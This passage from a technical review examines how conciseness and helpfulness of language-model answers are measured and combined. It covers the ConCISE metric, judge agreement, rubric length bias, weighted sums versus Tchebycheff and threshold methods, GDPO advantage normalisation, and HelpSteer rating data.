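This is a simplified form of the published formula. Ghafari and colleagues describe $|AS|$ and the other two terms as the *difference* in length between the answer and each shorter version, but that would give wordier answers higher scores. The scores rose with human ratings of conciseness, so the terms are presumably the lengths of the shorter versions. The formula has no term for the meaning check, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to a version that fails it.

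To validate ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded copy of each, with filler and repetition but no new facts. Three people rated the answers from 1 (very verbose) to 5 (very concise) and chose the more concise answer in pairs. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which language model did the compressing. ConCISE matched people's choices in 90% to 94% of the pairs.

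The pairwise result doesn't show that ConCISE measures more than length. GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded copies notably longer, so always choosing the shorter answer might have done equally well. Ghafari and colleagues didn't test a plain word count. They would also need pairs in which the longer answer was the more concise one.

ConCISE can rate an answer as concise even when it contains information the reader doesn't need, because removing that information would change the answer's meaning. Suppose a cook asks how long to boil a hen's egg, and the answer also gives times for quail, duck and ostrich eggs without repeating itself. The meaning check compares shortened versions with the original answer and doesn't include the question, so a version without the ostrich eggs would fail. The full answer could then score as concise. Borisov and colleagues make a similar criticism, that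 ConCISE treats the original answer as its own reference.

Ghafari and colleagues, who all work at an Australian bank, raise the opposite problem, that the compressing model may treat a financial disclosure as redundant when the bank is required to include it.

### Asking a judge about conciseness

For comparison, Ghafari and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking a language model how concise an answer is. When GPT rated answers from 0 to 10, its ratings had no detectable relation to human ratings (a correlation of −0.11). When it chose between two answers, it agreed with people 39% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

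Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, got a somewhat better result. Their model judge, Llama-3.1-70B, and human experts each decided whether an answer was at least as good as a reference answer on one dimension at a time. The judge and the experts agreed 63.2% of the time on conciseness, compared with 77.6% on factuality, 84.8% on proactivity (offering a safe alternative when refusing a request) and 98.4% on safety. Random guessing between two equally likely options would produce 50% agreement, so 63.2% is only modestly better than chance. Different model judges also disagreed with each other especially often about conciseness.

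Better instructions might help a judge score verbosity. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a verbosity scale from 0 to 4. The judge first works out the minimum needed to answer well, then considers whether each paragraph adds something new and useful. Under the instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a short reply with little content counts as "empty, not concise", and a long one full of useful content doesn't count as verbose.

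Both sets of instructions capture the meaning of conciseness better than a token count does. But a judge that doesn't know who asked about the eggs has to guess how much that person needed to know. Two sensible judges may guess differently, which may partly explain why agreement is so low.

Judges' scores can also replace token counts in training. *ConciseRL*, by Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, uses a judge's conciseness score as a reward, but applies it to the reasoning a model writes before its answer, not to the answer itself.

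### Ratings, reward models and rubrics

Helpfulness can't be counted the way words can, so every measure of it depends on someone's opinion of what a good answer contains. The most direct method is to ask people to rate answers, but a rating, like a "more helpful" label, doesn't show how much length affected the judgment. Human raters may also treat length as a sign of quality. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) describes this tendency in human essay graders, and finds that language models kept more strictly to the content the marking guide required.

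The second method is to score answers with a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the average score is the measure of helpfulness. The units are arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues, for example, multiplied their reward models' outputs by five to match the scale of another project's. Reward models may also reward length itself, if it helped to predict the labellers' choices.

The third method is a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, with points for each. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had doctors write 6,411 criteria for 1,536 medical questions. Given a laboratory report, for instance, a model may earn points for spotting an abnormal result, calculating an index from it, naming the relevant guideline and recommending a next step. A model's score is the share of available points it earns,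 but a single safety-critical error removes all the points for that question.

The doctors set the weights by clinical importance, without considering how long the answer should be, but scores still rose with length. Zhao and colleagues told two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to 406 of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. On average, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a score 0.058 higher. For comparison, ten models scored between 0.18 and 0.66 on this kind of question.

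Zhao and colleagues point out that an instruction to give more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the 0.058 doesn't measure what a model would gain by adding empty words. They used the figure to adjust all ten models' scores for length, which changed which model came second on one set of questions. If the extra characters contained correct medical advice, though, the adjustment took away points the answer had earned.

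*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found higher scores for longer medical answers. When the same judge graded answers to the same question, an answer twice as long as another tended to score 0.59 points higher on the rubric and rank 1.31 places better. This could mean that judges favour length, that longer answers are more complete, or both.

### Whether a helpfulness score can ignore length

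Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tried to separate these explanations. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. For a typical question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's overall, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks.

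Lin argues that, for the same question, an answer that covers more of the rubric is usually longer, and that a model that uses more words to cover the same points doesn't score higher. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the two models' answers were otherwise equally good. If Luna's answers were better, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference.

The result may also depend on having an official answer to grade against. When Lin removed both the official answers and the detailed criteria, the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks and the judges agreed less. Most everyday requests, including the one about eggs, have no official answer.

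Completeness and wordiness also get mixed up in legal research. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But the questions didn't require such long answers. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words. Much of the models' extra text was headings, background and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points.

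Even a rubric applied without length bias gives longer answers higher scores, up to a point, because it measures what an answer contains and not the time it takes to read. In the previous section's four-fact example, a rubric that used the facts' values as points would give the longest answer the full 15. But the hurried reader gains only 3 from that answer, less than from any of the shorter ones.

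Once an answer meets every criterion in a rubric, adding text doesn't raise its score and usually doesn't lower it. Some rubrics, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, deduct points for serious errors, so each extra sentence risks a lower score. Training on rubric scores therefore usually gives a model no reason to cut padding, but it doesn't necessarily make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on such scores reduced the average answer from 683 tokens to 364.

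A useful helpfulness score should fall when an answer leaves out an important fact, so it can't be completely independent of length. It is more reasonable to require that the score not rise when someone adds only padding. Testing this requires comparing answers that differ in length but have the same content.

Some researchers use several measures instead of one. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports how many tokens a method saves, how often it cuts answers off, a judge's score, and how much of the original answer's content remains. *One Token Away from Collapse* uses a judge to score coverage and helpfulness separately from verbosity and readability. If a shorter answer scores lower on coverage but not on readability, it has probably lost information and not just padding. These checks would catch "Lyon" or a blank reply, which a length limit rewards. But comparing content with the original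 answer can penalize good cuts, because the original may contain things the reader didn't need. If it included a note on altitude for a cook who lives by the sea, a version without the note would be better for her but score lower on coverage.

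## Why the separate scores are hard to combine into one

Separate scores don't show which of two answers is better overall if one is more helpful and the other more concise. A developer choosing between models still has to compare them, and most training algorithms can only raise a single number. *Scalarisation* means turning several scores into one number, usually with a weighted sum. For a policy $\pi$ with performance measures $J_i$ and a preference vector with weights $\lambda_i$, the weighted sum is

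$$\sum_i \lambda_i J_i(\pi).$$

Ana's and Ben's totals for the egg answers were weighted sums of this kind.

### A weight depends on the units

Suppose a detailed answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, while a brief answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for conciseness. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for conciseness, the detailed answer has the higher total, 2.4 to 2.3. If the judge had marked conciseness out of 50 instead of 10, every conciseness score would be five times as large, and the brief answer would have the higher total, 5.9 to 3.6, though neither answer had changed. Increasing the conciseness scores by a fifth would be enough to reverse the order.

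A weight of 0.7 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the units of the scores. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) similarly object to asking users for weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply.

The Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale of a reward model's scores. Only differences between rewards matter in that formula, and Zhong and colleagues prove that the same holds for a weighted sum of rewards. But the size of a difference reflects how reliably people agree, not how much they care. If labellers almost always agree about which answer is more concise, the conciseness rewards will be far apart, and conciseness could dominate the sum even if every labeller thought it minor.

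Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, and scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, they report a case where the average hides a bad imbalance between the two scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
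| Trained for both, with rescaled gradients | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refuses most requests, yet its average is higher than the starting model's. Halving the harmlessness scale would reverse that order, giving the harmlessness-only model −0.34 and the starting model 1.61. A conciseness score with a wide range could similarly raise the average of a model that gives blank replies.

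The rescaling in the last row applies to each score's *gradient*, which points in the direction where a small change to the model's parameters raises that score fastest. Multiplying a reward by five makes its gradient five times as long, so Li and colleagues divide each gradient by its length before combining them. The units of each reward then no longer affect the training step. But any weights a user supplies after this rescaling control each dimension's share of the step, and can no longer be read as how much conciseness a point of helpfulness is worth.

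### Answers that no weights select

Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping. A plumbing manual scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness, a short guide scores 4 on both, and a blank reply scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for conciseness. The guide is Pareto-optimal, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, the guide's total is always 4, while the manual's is ten times the weight on helpfulness and the blank reply's is ten times the weight on conciseness. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so either the manual or the blank reply totals at least 5.

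The egg answers come close to having the same problem. With scores of (4, 9) for the line, (7, 6) for the paragraph and (9, 2) for the page, the paragraph wins if the weight on helpfulness is between 1/2 and 2/3. If a judge had scored the paragraph one point lower on each dimension, it would still have been Pareto-optimal, but it would not have won under any weights. On a graph of the scores, the answer with the highest weighted sum is the point that a straight line touches first as it slides in from the top right, and a point that sits in a dent is never touched first.

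The *Tchebycheff rule* can reach such points, because it looks at the worst shortfall instead of the total. It needs an ideal score $z_i$ on each dimension, at least as high as any option achieves, and then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_i\; \lambda_i\,(J_i(\pi) - z_i).$$

The differences are zero or negative, so this minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. With an ideal of 10 on both dimensions and equal weights, that shortfall is 5 for the manual, 5 for the blank reply and 3 for the guide. The guide ranks first, as it does for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

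However, the rule ignores everything except the worst shortfall. Suppose another guide scores 4 for helpfulness and 6 for conciseness. It dominates the original guide, but both are 6 short of the ideal on helpfulness, so with equal weights the rule treats them as equally good. Zhong and colleagues cite a theorem that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when some weights make it best under this rule. That is true only if there is some way of breaking ties, as the two guides show. The rule's results also depend on the units, as a weighted sum's do, and somebody has to choose the ideal.

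### Tossing a coin between extremes

Zhong and colleagues argue that language models' trade-off curves don't have these dents, so weighted sums are enough. A model could reply with the manual half the time and a blank the other half. Its average scores would be (5, 5), higher than the guide's on both. Changing how often it gives each reply can produce any average on the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

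A set of scores is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set is best for some choice of weights, by a standard theorem in geometry. If mixing policies always makes the reachable scores convex, trying every choice of weights finds the whole front.

The coin toss gives half of the readers a manual and the other half nothing, so no reader gets a balanced answer. It looks balanced only because $J_i$ averages each dimension over all the answers before anyone compares the dimensions. Combining the scores within each answer first would reveal the imbalance. If the overall score of an answer were helpfulness times conciseness, the guide would score 16, and both the manual and the blank reply would score 0.

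The KL penalty helps a little, since it keeps some probability on every answer the starting model gives. Suppose the starting model gives the three replies equally often, the scores serve as rewards, and the weights are equal. By the formula from the first section, the trained model replies with the guide 16% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 1% if $\beta$ is 0.25.

### Whether the proof works

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy for every preference vector and that the model can represent any probability distribution over answers. Zhong and colleagues consider both assumptions easy to satisfy because language models are so flexible. But they freeze the original model and train only a small set of added parameters, into which they insert each user's weights. The flexibility of a whole language model doesn't show that this restricted version can represent every distribution.

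The mixing step also contains a mistake. Zhong and colleagues claim that a mixture of two policies scores exactly the average of their scores under all three versions of the performance measure. This is right for the average reward, since each policy supplies its share of the answers. But with the KL penalty or the supervised measure, the mixture scores at least the average and often more. The mistake is harmless because scoring above the straight line can't create a dent.

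The claim fails for DPO. The table shows two policies' probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers in one pair, assuming that $\beta$ is 1 and that the reference model gives the two answers equal probability.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | DPO measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
| Confident | 0.09 | 0.9 | −2.40 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.05 | 0.4505 | −2.30 |

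The average of the two policies' scores is −1.25, far better than the mixture's −2.30. The confident policy gives these two answers much more often than the cautious policy does, so it largely determines their ratio in the mixture. The proof scores each policy separately, as if the result of the coin flip were known, and averages the two scores, whereas DPO depends on the probabilities after mixing.

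Weighted sums can find the whole front for DPO too, if the model is flexible enough to represent every geometric-mean blend of two policies. Such a blend takes the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same question, so the blend's log-ratio is the average of the two policies' log-ratios. Because $\log \sigma$ curves downwards, the blend must score at least the average of the two policies' scores on every dimension. In this example, it gives the two answers equal probability and scores −0.69.

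This blend is also closer to what people usually mean by a compromise. Suppose one policy answers with a page 69% of the time, a paragraph 30% and a line 1%, and another has the page and line figures swapped. Choosing between the policies by coin toss produces a paragraph 30% of the time, while the blend produces one 64% of the time, because a paragraph is fairly likely under both policies.

### When the model has limited capacity

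Zhong and colleagues adapted the coin-toss argument from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), whose main finding is that weighted sums often miss part of the front. Hu and colleagues studied simple linear networks that predict several quantities from the same input through a single shared layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once. With fewer units, the tasks compete for them.

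They analysed the two extreme cases, one shared unit and one fewer shared unit than tasks. The reachable scores form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where the surfaces meet. Weighted sums find the whole front if it lies on a single surface, but generally not otherwise. In a simple random model with one shared unit, the probability that the front lies on a single surface falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

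One experiment tested this by training a network with one shared unit to predict three forces in a robot arm, using 100,000 random weightings of the three tasks. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two of the forces well. Much of the middle of the Pareto front, where all three predictions are reasonable, was not reached by any weighting. Two other algorithms, which look for steps that improve every task at once, did find solutions there.

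As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose using two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. Their calculation is valid because they measure the error of whichever network made the prediction. DPO has no such step, so the borrowed proof does not hold for it.

Their results cover only linear networks and the two extreme cases, and a language model has far more capacity. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that minimising a plain sum of the task losses, with standard techniques to stabilise training, matched or beat more complex methods on popular tests. So the gaps exist in theory but may matter little in practice.

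A weighted sum can cause problems during training even without a gap. The gradients for two aims can point in nearly opposite directions, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, which lists conciseness among the competing aims. A step weighted 0.8 towards helpfulness may then make answers less concise, even if some other step would have improved both. Their method shifts each step towards the aim that is gaining least, but caps each aim's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. They prove that training converges to a stationary point of the same weighted sum, so the correction seems to affect the course of training more than its end point.

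### Whose weights count

The averaged-labeller theorem, which came up in the first section, gives a formula for the weights that pooled training data produce. If labeller $h$ supplies a share $p^h$ of the labels and gives dimension $i$ a weight of $\lambda_i^h$, the pooled weight is

$$\lambda_i^{\text{pooled}} = \sum_h p^h \lambda_i^h.$$

The pooled weight depends on both the labellers' opinions and the share of the data each one labels. Ana's weight on helpfulness is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.4. If Ana labels more than two-thirds of the data, the pooled weight rises above 2/3 and her favourite, the page, wins. If she labels less than a quarter, Ben's favourite, the line, wins. In between, as with the even split described earlier, the paragraph wins. A developer who hires more people like Ana therefore shifts the model's trade-off toward helpfulness, even without deciding to.

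If all the labellers prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer also scores higher under the pooled weights, because the pooled total is an average of the labellers' own totals. But this depends on the theorem's assumption that the labellers differ only in their weights, and Ana and Ben might also disagree about how helpful the page is. The theorem also can't account for Ana caring more than Ben about the whole question, because everyone's weights sum to one.

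### Rewards that cancel during training

Even if everyone accepts the weights, they may not hold during training. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model being trained write several answers to each question and compares them. Developers with more than one reward usually add up each answer's rewards first. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals are spread, to get the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative ones less probable.

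*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the spread can erase important differences. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and another for being short. In one group of two answers, a correct, short answer scores 2 and a wrong, long one scores 0. In a second group, a correct but long answer scores 1 and a wrong, long one scores 0. The advantages in both groups are 0.71 and −0.71, so the algorithm reinforces the long correct answer as strongly as the short one.

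Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately, then adds the results. The correct, short answer now gets 1.41 and the correct, long one 0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across many questions. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same collapse and remedy. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

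GDPO doesn't separate every tie. If one answer is correct but long and the other is wrong but short, both totals are 1, and with equal weights neither answer gets an advantage under either method. When every total is 1, each answer's gain on one reward equals its loss on the other. The advantages therefore also cancel to zero in a similar group of three answers, although Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO distinguishes them.

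Normalising each reward separately also removes the problem of units, since multiplying a reward by five multiplies its spread by five, and dividing by the spread cancels the change. But the penalty for exceeding the length limit then varies from question to question. In a group of 16 answers, if half are too long, the answers within the limit get an advantage 1.9 higher than the rest. If only one is too long, the difference is 4.

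Liu and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The limit includes the model's written working, so the results reflect total length, not how concise the final answers were. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult school competition. Each cell gives the share of responses that were correct, then the share that exceeded the limit.

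| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures here, though not on every test. Shortening its answers still lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy by almost seven percentage points. On MATH, an easier set of problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy under GDPO went from 93.6% to 93.9%, while the share of overlong answers fell from 26.0% to 0.1%. The same weight on length therefore affected easy and hard questions very differently.

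When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the models learned to do it within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy dropped during that time. A developer who lowers the weight on conciseness a little may therefore see no change.

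### Thresholds and priorities

Instead of weighting the scores, a developer can maximise the most important one and set a minimum for the others. In the tap example, choosing the most helpful reply with a conciseness score of at least 3 selects the guide. The result can be sensitive to the minimum, though. A minimum of 4 also selects the guide, but a minimum of 5 selects a blank reply.

Agnihotri and colleagues use thresholds in their method, multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO), and show that its solution has the same form as the solution for a weighted sum. The primary dimension has a weight of 1. Each threshold on another dimension implies a weight, which the algorithm finds by raising the weight whenever that dimension is below its threshold.

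They also acknowledge that the right thresholds are unknown in practice, so they set each one to a fraction of the model's score from a certain number of steps earlier. This keeps scores on the secondary dimensions from collapsing, but it ties the minimum to the model's past performance rather than to what readers need.

MOPO's thresholds apply to averages, so a model could still meet them with the coin toss between the manual and a blank reply. Leaving aside the KL penalty, it could meet an average conciseness threshold of 3 by giving the manual 70% of the time and a blank reply 30% of the time. Its average helpfulness would be 7, compared with 4 for the guide. In one test, Agnihotri and colleagues required answers to stay within a range of lengths. The average length was always within the range, but individual answers may have fallen outside it. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method,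 Safe RLHF, as setting a limit that each answer has to satisfy, which would rule out the coin toss.

A simpler approach is to train only on pairs where the same answer wins on every dimension. Such pairs can teach a model to cut padding when the shorter answer is also more helpful. They contain no information about trade-offs, because the dataset excludes every pair in which the dimensions conflict. Agnihotri and colleagues tried this approach with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their DPO model, trained from the open model Zephyr-7B, scored 0.34 on helpfulness and 0.38 on harmlessness, compared with 0.53 and 0.51 for MOPO.

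A developer can also rank the dimensions by priority. If helpfulness strictly comes first, conciseness only breaks ties. Exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so a page-long answer that scores 9.01 for helpfulness would beat a one-paragraph answer that scores 9.00. A priority rule therefore has to define "helpful enough", the point at which conciseness starts to count.

Answers in mathematics are either right or wrong, so Liu and colleagues tried giving the point for length only to correct ones. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME rose from 55.4% before training to 57.7%, and 12.3% of its answers were over the length limit. The weight on length also began to work as intended, with lower weights steadily producing more overlong answers. This method is harder to apply to questions like the one about eggs, where nobody can mark an answer's helpfulness as simply right or wrong.

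### Transforming the rewards first

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change what goes into it. For each dimension, they choose a reference answer that is good enough, with reward $r_i^{\text{ref}}$, and add up

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma$ of the difference between an answer's score and the reference's score is the probability that a labeller prefers the answer. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures the chance that an answer is good on every dimension.

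Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two dimensions, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw rewards gives both answers the same total, because a very strong score on one dimension makes up for a weak one on the other. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the uneven one. The transformation also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already very good. With $\beta$ at 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the policy about ten times as likely to give it under raw rewards, but only about 1% more likely after the transformation. A page that is barely more helpful than a good paragraph would gain very little reward for its extra detail.

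In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, summing the transformed rewards worked better than summing the raw ones at every strength of the KL penalty. But the transformation needs a reference for each quality, which can be hard to choose. The references for harmlessness were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the rewards for 64 sampled answers to each question. Conciseness has no obvious reference, since a good length for one reader is too long for another.

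The method also assumes that judgments of a given answer on different dimensions are independent, which is doubtful for helpfulness and conciseness. Suppose half of readers want detail and find a page-long answer both helpful and concise enough, while the other half are in a hurry and find it neither. The chance that a reader finds the answer both helpful and concise enough is 50%, but multiplying the two separate 50% chances gives 25%.

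### Reporting every score, or settling on one

Evaluators can also report the scores separately in a table, which keeps every result visible and lets readers apply their own weights. But a table ranks two models only when one dominates the other, which becomes less likely with every added dimension. If each model were equally likely to score higher on each dimension, independently of the other dimensions, one would dominate the other half the time with two dimensions and about once in 500 comparisons with ten, the largest number that Zhong and colleagues tried. Dominance is even rarer when dimensions conflict, as helpfulness and conciseness do.

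A developer has to release a model with some default length. A developer who picks the paragraph over the other two egg answers is acting as if helpfulness had a weight between 1/2 and 2/3, even if she never writes a number down. Leaving the weight unstated makes the choice harder for others to check. If her preferences were inconsistent, so that she preferred the manual to the guide, the guide to the blank reply, and the blank reply to the manual, she could always find a reason to replace whichever one she had chosen.

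This is a good argument for a single score, but it doesn't show that the score should be a weighted sum. Choosing the guide over both the manual and the blank reply is consistent, and multiplying the two scores or using the Tchebycheff rule would lead to the same choice. No set of fixed weights would, because fixed weights give a point of conciseness the same value whether the reader has a manual or a blank reply.

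Whatever the formula, most people would find the exchange rate easier to judge in tokens than as a weight such as 0.8. Zhong and colleagues' conciseness reward falls by one point for every 50 tokens past its 50-token threshold. If Ana applied her weights to that reward, she would accept up to 200 extra tokens for one more point of helpfulness, while Ben would accept about 33.

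## What human ratings show about helpfulness and length

Researchers can try to estimate how people trade helpfulness against length if the same people score the same answers for both. Most preference data records only which answer a rater preferred, but NVIDIA has published a series of datasets with separate scores. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first. About 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness includes completeness, coherence includes avoiding repetition, and complexity is how advanced the language is.

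### What a verbosity score means

The verbosity scale runs from 0 (as short as possible) to 4 (particularly long or detailed), relative to what the user would expect. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, but a reply that restates the question and adds a reason is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different scores, so the scale is more informative than a word count.

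The score still doesn't measure conciseness. A long answer gets a 4 whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a page of padding about eggs would score the same as a page of useful advice. Raters had to mark repetition down under coherence instead.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset, includes two worked examples from the raters' guide, and the shorter answer is rated more helpful in only the first. In that example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3 and 2. In the second example, a user wants a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. A list of about 20 items gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, while a much shorter reply that blames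 eczema on poor hygiene and a tainted soul gets 1 for both.

### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2

The table shows how strongly each score correlated with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
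| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A straight-line fit on verbosity accounted for 6.5% of the variation in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and 0.4% in HelpSteer2, based on the squared correlations. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's raters less when they judged helpfulness.

That may be right, but much else changed between the versions. Many of HelpSteer's prompts came with a long document to summarise or search, whereas over 95% of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. One NVIDIA model wrote all the HelpSteer answers, while several models and some people wrote the HelpSteer2 answers, and the average length rose from 497 to 1,493 characters. At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 answer, compared with one for HelpSteer, and they rated two answers to the same prompt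 in succession.

HelpSteer2's longer answers could by themselves have lowered the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. Suppose that answers with verbosity scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common and get helpfulness scores of 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. The correlation is zero even though length strongly affects the ratings, because raters penalize answers that are too short and too long equally. HelpSteer's average verbosity was 1.53, so its answers were mostly on the short side, where adding detail would help. HelpSteer2's average was 2.00, the middle of the scale.

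In the original HelpSteer data, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, based on the correlation between the two, and all four of the other attributes together account for 73.0%. Once an answer's correctness and completeness are known, its verbosity therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of its helpfulness score. This suggests that longer answers were rated more helpful mostly because they were more complete.

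However, the same person gave all five scores. A rater impressed by a long answer might score it higher for correctness as well as helpfulness, and any length bias would then be hidden in the correctness score.

### How far raters agree

Several people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, so Wang and colleagues could measure how well the raters agreed. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The score is 0 when raters agree only as much as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly.

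| Dimension | Initial ratings | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 |

People agreed less about whether an answer was long for its purpose than about whether it was helpful. Similarly, in the study by Janiak and colleagues, model judges and experts agreed little with each other about conciseness. Part of the difference in people's agreement may be statistical, because kappa tends to be lower when scores vary little, and verbosity scores varied only about 60% as much as helpfulness scores.

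The final figures also depend partly on which ratings NVIDIA and its contractor kept. They clarified the instructions and removed unreliable raters, but they also filtered out disagreement, much as the first section described for HelpSteer3-Preference. They discarded about half of all ratings.

Raters disagree about verbosity, and this noise weakens the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. The standard correction for noise would raise the correlation in HelpSteer2 from 0.06 to at most about 0.09, so noise isn't the main reason the correlation is so low.

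For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the raters also compared the two answers. Their agreement on which answer was better, and by how much, was 0.49 at first and 0.88 after similar filtering. Raters therefore agreed slightly more on the overall choice than on any single score, even though the choice requires weighing all the qualities together.

### What raters were told about length

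Raters in these comparisons had instructions to penalise verbosity and irrelevant information, and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. A small preference for shorter answers in close cases may therefore reflect the instructions rather than the raters' own taste.

In the guide's examples, however, the preferred answer is the longer one. In a pair about photosynthesis, it is about twice as long as the other, and the sample explanation credits it with additional facts. In a pair about renewable energy, it has 50 words to the other's 43, and the explanation again mentions additional information. Both examples are consistent with the rule because the extra text is relevant, but a rater who skimmed them might learn to prefer longer answers.

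For HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset described earlier, Wang and colleagues separated length from preference more carefully. The verbosity score should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Irrelevant detail lowers the coherence score, missing information lowers the correctness score, and the shorter answer is still preferred in a tie. They also changed the definition of helpfulness. The top score used to require an answer "completely aligned with the spirit" of the request, and now the answer must also be to the point, with no unnecessary information. Because the helpfulness score now includes conciseness, correlations from this version wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones.

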